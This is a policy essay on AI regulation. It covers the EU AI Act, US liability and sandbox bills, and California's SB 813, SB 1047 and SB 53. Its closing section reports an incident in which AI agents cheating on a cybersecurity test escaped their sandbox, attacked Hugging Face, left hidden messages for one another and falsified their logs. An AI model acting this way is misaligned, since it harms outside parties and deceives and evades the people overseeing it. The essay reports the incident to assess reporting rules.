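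France also had a company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that April, was Europe's best hope of a competitor to OpenAI. Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, was advising the company and lobbying against the stricter rules. In February 2024, after the governments had approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment. The deal annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep European AI independent of American companies.

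The deal negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 kept binding duties on models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

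France won some concessions. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which keeps part of the self-regulation idea but backs it with a legal duty. Developers of freely available models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. Three days after the deal, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. France withheld its support until shortly before the governments approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

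### The Paris summit

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and devoted it to safety. At the second, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Macron hosted the third, which he called the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Safety became one topic alongside jobs, culture and the public uses of AI.

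Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres, and promised simpler rules. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, and Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with global governance and national security. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

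Macron's change of emphasis won very little from the Trump administration or investors. He had moved a long way towards the American position, but the administration still would not sign the summit's statement, which contained no binding commitments. France did get investment pledges, but companies wanted French nuclear electricity and might well have come whatever the summit said about safety. The summit did at least set a tone. During the same two days, the European Commission dropped its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

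### Simplification and delay

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused. In November France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules, and the next day the Commission proposed one in its Digital Omnibus package. The Commission had a practical reason as well as a political one, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late.

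The European Parliament approved the simplification in June 2026, and its *AI Act* (2026) described the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

As of late 2026, high-risk systems such as recruitment software have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before, and the later group of high-risk rules applies from August 2028. The duties have not changed, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), and the rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI took effect on time on 2 August 2026. The power of the AI Office, a department of the Commission, to enforce the duties on general-purpose models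 also took effect on time that day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

Parliament and the governments also added bans on "nudifier" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child abuse material. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* lists these bans alongside lighter duties for small organisations. The deregulatory package probably included them because hardly anyone wanted to vote against them.

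Critics of the Act were disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels used the language of competitiveness and mainly gained time. Supporters of the Act could take some comfort from this, but the delay is also a concession. Until December 2027, job applicants wrongly rejected by an AI system will have fewer protections than the Act promised for 2026, and the EU could delay the rules again.

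### The two bargains in the ledger

The cases are only roughly parallel, because Labour created the regulator it later criticised, while Macron was trying to change a law others had drafted. The four questions still show how the cases differ.

| | Blair and Brown on the FSA | Macron on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What did supporters of regulation concede? | In law, a duty to consider innovation and competitiveness; in practice, close supervision of large banks | A delay of 16 months for the main high-risk rules, lighter duties for small firms and exemptions for some open models |
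| What did they gain? | A single regulator with wide powers, and the City's goodwill and tax revenue | Binding duties on the most powerful models, with fines |
| Who paid? | Taxpayers, and people who lost jobs in the recession | People whom high-risk systems assess before the rules apply |
| How long did the gain last? | Until the crisis of 2007–08; the FSA itself closed in 2013 | Still in force in late 2026 |

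Labour's talk of light-touch regulation probably conceded more than many of the concessions that legislators write down, because a regulator can apply a rule differently when its political master calls the rule light. The ledger's British column misses this effect, since it would score almost all of that talk as packaging that conceded nothing.

### Did the centre keep its voters?

Labour won in 1997 with 13.5 million votes, in 2001 with 10.7 million and in 2005 with 9.6 million. It lost in 2010 with 8.6 million and did not return to government until 2024. For its first two terms, the party clearly held many middle-class voters who had distrusted it, helped by a growing economy. The later decline owes a great deal to the Iraq war, so the settlement with the City does not explain all of it. But that settlement rested on Labour's new reputation for economic competence, which the crash destroyed.

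Macron won 66% of the vote against Marine Le Pen in the 2017 run-off and 58.5% in 2022, and then lost his majority in parliament. In the European elections of June 2024, his list took less than 15% and Le Pen's party more than 31%. He called an early parliamentary election and lost more seats. His pension reform and the fuel tax protests hurt him far more than anything he said about AI, which few French voters were thinking about.

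Neither Blair's record nor Macron's gives politicians much reason to expect lasting gratitude from the other side's voters. Taking up the case against regulation helped Blair win elections while the economy grew. There is no good evidence that it won Macron any votes, and his intended audience was probably companies and foreign investors.

### Statute or signals?

In Britain, regulation weakened mostly through signals from ministers. Parliament never told the FSA to assign six people to supervise HSBC. But the statute contributed, because a regulator with a legal duty to consider competitiveness can treat a minister's complaint about it as part of its job. Parliament dropped that duty when it replaced the FSA, and restored a version of it for the new regulators in 2023. On Christmas Eve 2024, a Labour prime minister and two colleagues wrote to Britain's most powerful regulators asking for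 ideas to support growth. Salem (2025) reports in *How the FCA Can Do More to Back Growth* that the chancellor had said a few weeks earlier that attempts to eliminate risk-taking had "gone too far".

In the EU, companies asked for a pause and the Commission refused. The deadlines moved only after Parliament and the member governments passed an amending law, and the duties on general-purpose models stayed as they were. Because the rules set fixed dates and a numerical threshold, regulators had less room to respond to political signals alone.

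That protection does more to keep the duties in law than to ensure they are enforced. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI, so it has less formal independence than the FSA had. It can now demand documents and impose fines, but a Commission that wanted to reassure industry could give it too few staff to do either.

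## Which AI safety rules can truthfully be called pro-innovation or deregulatory?

When British ministers praised bank supervision for being light, the supervisors felt they had to show that it was. Regulators enforcing an AI safety law could feel similar pressure if its sponsors sell it as pro-innovation, so it matters whether the description is true.

A rule can truthfully be called pro-innovation if companies would probably build more useful AI because of it, or customers would adopt more. It can be called deregulatory only if it leaves developers with fewer binding duties than before, which requires an existing burden to remove. Food processors had such a burden in 1996, when the zero-risk rule threatened their fungicides. Congress has never passed a general safety law for frontier models, so the sponsor of a federal bill can offer developers relief only from state AI laws, from rules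 that agencies wrote for other purposes, or from lawsuits.

Relief from lawsuits could be worth a lot to AI developers. California's civil code generally requires people to pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That rule covers AI developers even though it doesn't mention AI.

### Eight rules, from the lightest to the heaviest

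| Rule | What a developer must do | Pro-innovation claim that holds up | What would make it deregulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Write, publish and follow a plan for limiting catastrophic risks | Costs little, and small firms are usually exempt | One weaker federal version in place of the state laws |
| Incident reports | Tell a public authority about serious failures | Other developers can learn from them, if the authority shares the lessons | One short report in place of several |
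| Independent audits | Pay an outside body to check compliance and give it access | Customers can trust the developer more, if the auditors are good | An audit that replaces inspections or limits lawsuits |
| Single national standard | Follow one set of rules in every state | Lower legal costs | Preemption of stricter state laws |
| Government testing | Give government experts access to a model, perhaps before release | Developers learn about weapons risks they can't easily study | A test that exempts the model from other checks |
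| Duty of care with liability | Take reasonable care, and pay for harm after failing to | Developers choose their own precautions | A safe harbour or a cap on damages |
| Licensing | Get permission before releasing a model | Public trust, where fear is holding back adoption | Protection from lawsuits and state rules that outweighs the burden of the licence |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Stop or slow development at a set point | Avoiding a disaster that would set back the whole field | Nothing, while the limit binds |

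Requiring developers to publish a safety framework adds little to what careful ones already do. California and New York now require the frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Such a law protects a careful company from a rival that quietly abandons its framework. But developers write the frameworks themselves, so they can most easily avoid fines by promising less.

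Incident-reporting rules can more plausibly be called pro-innovation. Airlines and pilots have learned from other people's near misses for decades through confidential reporting. AI developers could likewise learn that someone had found a way around a common safeguard, but only if the authority receiving the reports passes the information on.

Whether an audit requirement can truthfully be called pro-innovation depends on who the auditors are. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. California had tried several times to require AI audits and failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) attributes these failures to the lack of any system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.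 It quotes a letter from four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, that calls the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The Chamber and TechNet then objected to a bill that would have created the missing system, arguing, among other things, that it would be hard to find seven commissioners who understand every use of AI. A sponsor who meets an industry's stated objection may still not win its support.

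The single national standard is hard to place on this scale because its burden depends on its content. It would save money, though perhaps less than its supporters suggest, since New York's law is almost identical to California's and, by the German Marshall Fund's count, seven other states had introduced bills that borrow from the two. Audit rules may differ more between states. TechNet points to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut, and Illinois has its own.

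Government testing can help developers by catching dangerous answers that their own testers would miss, because government scientists know things about nuclear and biological weapons that the law keeps from most companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal testing role in October 2026 (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The case for calling such testing pro-innovation weakens if developers must wait for the results, especially if there are too few testers to keep up.

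Sponsors of a duty of care should promote it for the freedom it gives developers to choose their own precautions and change them as the technology changes. They often promise legal certainty instead, but "reasonable care" is vague on purpose, and a court decides what it meant only after someone has been harmed. A checklist offers certainty, but it gives a company little reason to look for dangers that aren't on the list. Legislators have tried to combine the two kinds of rule. In September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft with a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and preemption of state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, a House Democrat went further on liability, with a draft that would make it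 easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Supporters of licensing can call it pro-innovation by pointing to aviation, where passengers board planes without inspecting them because they trust that someone else has. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar regime for AI, in a passage quoted by the California Assembly committee. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic may well believe this is necessary, but a large developer can also afford tests that would strain a new competitor.

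A licence can even reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits. In the United States, federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law, while approval of a brand-name drug usually doesn't. An AI licence modelled on device approval would be partly deregulatory, but people injured by an approved model would lose many of their claims under state law.

Limits on AI capabilities cannot truthfully be called pro-innovation or deregulatory, because their purpose is to stop developers from building something they want to build. The best-known example is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause might leave more money and talent for applying existing models, and it might prevent an accident that would turn the public against AI. Both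 arguments are reasonable, but a sponsor who used them to call a pause pro-innovation could expect to be corrected.

### Relief from lawsuits

Some proposals offer developers relief on condition that they do something for safety. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced one such proposal, the RISE Act, in June 2025. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, her office presented liability as a barrier to innovation and complained of a patchwork of state standards.

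The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in serving clients. It would protect a developer from civil liability for a product's errors if the developer publishes a model card and the model specification, and explains the product's known weaknesses to professionals. The model card describes the training data, tests, limits and risks. The model specification includes the hidden instructions the model receives and the guidance that shaped its training. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction.

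If a radiologist uses an AI product that misses a tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist, but could sue the developer only if it had acted recklessly or wilfully. The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new fault. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses this protection.

The RISE Act's disclosure rules are demanding, and a safety advocate might be glad to have them. In exchange, though, the bill would remove developers' liability where it does the most good. Its definition of an error includes false or misleading output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, and preventing foreseeable harm is the main purpose of negligence law. The bill also wouldn't cover a catastrophe such as a biological attack, because that doesn't involve a professional serving a client. The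 Act can fairly be called deregulatory, but it is not really a frontier safety law. As of June 2026 it was still in committee (PolicySoup's *S. 2081*).

California's SB 813 began as a broader version of the same exchange. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025 with the backing of Fathom, a nonprofit. The attorney general would appoint private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that the product was certified at the time, and the case would fail unless the victim proved intentional misconduct.

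The Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The certifiers would also compete for developers' business, which could tempt them to lower their standards. Fathom expected only a handful of organisations to qualify and counted itself among them.

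Supporters called the bill a "third-way" model, the phrase Clinton and Blair had used for their politics. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praised it for managing risk without heavy-handed rules, but warned against deciding too early who should certify good faith. Few others supported it. The Chamber of Commerce found its terms vague and objected that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. Trial lawyers objected that courts could already consider whether a company had complied with good standards. Fathom and 21 individuals registered their support.

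McNerney then weakened the legal protection in stages. In April 2025 he agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Victims generally have to prove negligence anyway, so the presumption was worth much less to developers. The Judiciary Committee passed the new version 10 to 0 (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813*, 2025), but the appropriations committee held it back that May (Plural Policy).

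The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no safe harbour. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), which is close to what the trial lawyers said courts could already do. It also doesn't require anyone to be audited. A state agency has until 2028 to decide how it will approve independent verification organisations, and a companion law creates a register of AI auditors (CIO Dive). Companies may pay their auditors market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic had proposed a stricter rule, under which evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and government or pooled money would keep them independent.

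McNerney called SB 813 "an innovative and pragmatic approach" both in 2025, when it offered immunity, and in 2026, when it offered none. His office's final description of the bill, a "voluntary flexible framework," is accurate (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, which is easier when no one loses anything under a bill. Safety advocates gained the beginning of an auditing profession, which will matter if other laws require audits. Fathom meanwhile planned to take the original exchange of certification for immunity to other states (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025).

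### Relief from federal rules

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Imagine a company that wants to run delivery vans without drivers, under federal safety rules that assume a human at the wheel. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) and the appeals process that Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes, it would proceed as follows:

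1. The company asks the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive the rules, and explains the benefits, the risks and how it would reduce them.
2. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agency that enforces the rules. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it doesn't object.
3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP, which has the last word.
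4. The waiver lasts up to two years. OSTP can renew it four times, for a total of ten years.
5. Each year OSTP tells Congress which rules to repeal or amend for good, and simple majorities in both houses can do it.

OSTP can also apply for waivers itself and then decide its own appeals. The bill defines the rules it covers as the Congressional Review Act does, but without a time limit, so it would reach rules that are decades old. It also reverses the most successful feature of the 1996 pesticide law, under which a gap in the evidence led to a stricter limit, because an agency short of staff would lose its rule by failing to answer.

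The chip designer Arm, like other supporters of Cruz's bill, welcomed it for bringing "clarity and predictability", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. That predictability is doubtful, because a company would be relying on a two-year waiver from a political office that the next president could run quite differently. A much better argument for the bill is that some old rules no longer fit. But as Kraus points out, driverless cars probably need new standards, and the bill does nothing to favour rewriting a rule over abolishing it.

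The American Prospect objects that the SANDBOX Act appears to set no limit on how many rules a waiver application can cover or how many applications a company can file. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the bill would enable deregulation well beyond AI. The bill would not, however, let OSTP waive statutes, state laws or people's right to sue. The RISE Act would block some of those lawsuits but leave agency rules alone. If Congress passed both bills, some people harmed by AI could lose both the protection of agency rules and the ability to sue.

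Cruz has also cited Clinton as a precedent. In 2024 he and the former senator Phil Gramm credited Clinton's hands-off approach to the early internet with "extraordinary economic growth and prosperity". Kraus answers that Clinton's administration also sued Microsoft for abusing its market power, and that Clinton signed a children's privacy law.

By May 2026 the SANDBOX Act had not advanced since it was referred to Cruz's own committee (LegisLetter's *S. 2750*). A cryptocurrency bill included a narrower sandbox for financial companies, called "AI Innovation Labs", and in August 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove it (PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026)).

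Regulatory sandboxes don't have to be deregulatory. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them, and companies that follow the supervisors' guidance in good faith avoid fines. This gives companies legal certainty and lets regulators see products early.

### Can regulation raise innovation?

Sponsors who call a strict rule pro-innovation are relying, knowingly or not, on an argument by the business economist Michael Porter. He proposed in 1991, and again in a longer 1995 paper with Claas van der Linde, that strict, well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. He argued that pollution is often wasted material and that managers overlook savings until a rule makes them look. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that if the savings were real, most companies would not need a law to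 find them.

Later researchers separated two versions of the claim. In the weak version, regulation leads companies to innovate more in the area it covers. In the strong version, it leaves them better off overall. A 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues found the weak version fairly well established and the evidence on the strong version mixed. Even the weak version needs care, though. In an influential 1997 study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, American industries that spent more on complying with environmental rules later spent more on research but didn't obtain noticeably more patents. In 2018 Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined 103 studies and found that benefits were more likely to appear for whole countries or regions than for single firms.

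That last result is politically awkward, because companies that lobby against a rule may be right about their own costs even when the country gains from it.

Most of this evidence concerns pollution, and AI differs in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case that safety rules help innovation. Training a model on human ratings of its answers grew partly out of AI safety research and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, but companies adopted it though no law required it. Digital regulation has a less encouraging record. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the arrival of new ones fell by half, according to a study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues. Some of the lost apps were probably of little value, and the app count doesn't measure the privacy people gained.

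There is little direct evidence on the effects of AI rules. In a 2025 survey that Kraus cites, 59% of small European technology companies developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% in the United States. A trade association commissioned the survey, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators. The American figure is also high for a country with no general AI law, which suggests that much of the delay comes from other rules.

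Estimates of the cost of compliance depend heavily on which of the required practices a company already has in place. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers whose figures it used replied that the highest costs applied only to companies with none of the required practices in place.

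Fixed costs explain why small firms worry most. The Commission's researchers estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay at least €193,000 to set one up. That is almost 10% of annual revenue for a firm with €2 million in sales and 0.02% for one with €1 billion. Most frontier safety laws avoid the problem by exempting smaller developers. Supporters can then truthfully say that these laws protect small firms, but only because of the exemption.

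Size thresholds can also discourage innovation. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour rules that begin at 50 employees and found that firms just below the threshold innovated less to avoid growing past it. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%, mainly by discouraging small improvements. A revenue threshold of $500 million should matter less, because few companies would give up that much growth to avoid an annual audit.

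On this evidence, a sponsor can fairly say that a modest rule for the largest developers will do little harm to innovation and may lead to better safety technology. The research does not support the stronger claim that safety rules pay for themselves.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies, and the two cases are a useful test of what a change of wording does. In February, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" (the U.S. Department of Commerce's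 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mission before | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | Define and advance the science of AI safety |
| Mission after | Focus on serious risks to security | Evaluate and enhance American innovation, while keeping AI systems secure |
| Testing that continued | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
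| Work dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and "responsible AI" |
| Work added or given more weight | Criminal misuse, with the interior ministry | Foreign models, and opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Money and staff | £100 million at the start; more than 100 technical staff | Up to $10 million in 2024; first director left in February 2025 |

In Britain the change was mostly in presentation. The institute kept its leaders and its work on dangerous capabilities, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, a subject few people would classify as security.

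Observers disagree about how much the American institute changed when it was renamed CAISI. FedScoop thought its main role looked "more or less the same", while Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. FedScoop is right about the core work, since the institute already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and Lutnick's statement kept voluntary agreements and tests for the most serious risks. But the wider role has changed, as Carvao argues. CAISI now has the job of guarding American companies against foreign rules, so the body that looks for dangers in their products also represents their commercial interests abroad. The FSA's duty to consider competitiveness created a similar conflict.

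The new name may also have saved the American institute. It had grown out of a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in his first week back in office, and could easily have disappeared too. Instead, Trump's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. It seems unlikely that a body with "safety" in its name would have been given the same task, though nobody can prove it.

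## What did California drop to get an AI safety law signed?

A new name may have helped to save the American testing institute, but California's first AI safety bill failed even with "innovation" in its title. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, called SB 1047 the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans. It drops SB 1047's requirements that they take reasonable care, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down.

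### The innovation argument against SB 1047

SB 1047 put duties on developers before they had trained a model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the main ones were to protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that satisfied a duty of reasonable care. The aim was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

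Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In a letter that August, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that regulating frontier models should be left to Congress. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress also took the unusual step of writing to Newsom about a state bill. They called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

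Newsom made two arguments in his veto message, quoted by The Hill. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might end up "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The second argument explains the veto better. The first, taken literally, is a reason to regulate more companies, but SB 53 also covers only the largest models and puts its main duties on fewer developers.

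Wiener had made large concessions by then. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the final bill would have let the attorney general fine a careless developer only if the carelessness had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Before such a harm, the state could only have asked a court for an order. Wiener had also dropped a plan for a new state division to oversee frontier models. These changes persuaded Anthropic, which told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom still did not sign it.

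### A report that both men could use

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to propose a framework for frontier models. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. It opened with AI's promise for science and the economy, and presented safeguards as a way to support innovation.

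SB 53 was then a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and the state Senate had passed it 37 to 0. In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to require safety disclosures, and his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the governor's experts. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The bill's opening findings use much the same language as the report. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) first states that California leads the world in AI innovation. It then promises "targeted interventions" that balance benefits against risks, and promises to avoid burdening smaller companies. Newsom offered the law to other states as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

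The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill from the same author and on the same subject as SB 1047. The pro-innovation language alone cannot have persuaded him, since SB 1047 had included it too. The bills differed in what they required companies to do.

### The two bills, clause by clause

The table compares SB 1047 as Newsom vetoed it with SB 53 as he signed it. The SB 1047 details come from the California Legislature's *SB 1047* and summaries by Pillsbury and Inside Global Tech.

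| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost of over $100 million | Same computing threshold; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Kept, for fewer companies |
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Dropped |
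| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down completely | None | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an outside auditor | Describe how the company uses outside assessors | Dropped |
| Liability | State can sue for damages as well as fines | State can sue for fines | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Cut |
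| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Kept, but weaker |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on risk | Employees who work on safety risks; large developers must provide an anonymous channel | Kept, but narrower |
| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute, a public cloud for researchers and start-ups | Same | Kept |
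| Data centres | Operators must check who is buying large amounts of computing | None | Dropped |
| Internal use of models | No separate report | Summary of risks to the state every three months | Added |

California cut the penalties sharply. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

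In the signed law, the duty of care is no longer a requirement, though the findings state that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A developer must describe how it handles ten subjects, including cybersecurity and models that evade oversight, and then do what it described.

Some of these changes came in the last weeks of the session. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) adds that late amendments reduced the number of people whom the whistleblower rules protect. Those protections matter because the state has few other ways to learn that a company has broken its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025)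 notes that enforcement would rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because it leaves companies room to experiment. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) instead defend it as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. They argue that acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so a law that makes companies reveal what they know is a sensible place to start. Their defence can be tested, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the state had something serious to learn about by that summer.

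### The incident SB 53 missed

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, and they were trying to steal the answers. They escaped the test environment onto the internet, left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

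On 10 August Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and three require people to have been hurt or a catastrophe to have happened. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

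The attack arguably came close to the fourth definition, since the agents falsified logs and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. But the company could reply that stealing test answers does not make a catastrophe materially more likely, and the company itself decides whether to file a report. According to Mission Local, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law. This reporting gap is a more serious failure than a missing penalty would be, because SB 53's main purpose was to give the state early evidence of danger.

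Wiener, who was running for Congress, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the bill would have required OpenAI to report it. Even if nobody was hurt, the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The duties to secure the model and to be able to shut it down would also have applied. But the ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. SB 1047 would have given the state a better chance of hearing about the attack quickly, but might not have prevented it.

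Audits might have helped more. The research organisation METR and its partner Redwood Research investigated the attack, but only because OpenAI allowed it. They agreed to limit their study to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate would have been better able to refuse such terms.

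### Frameworks, promises and a lawsuit

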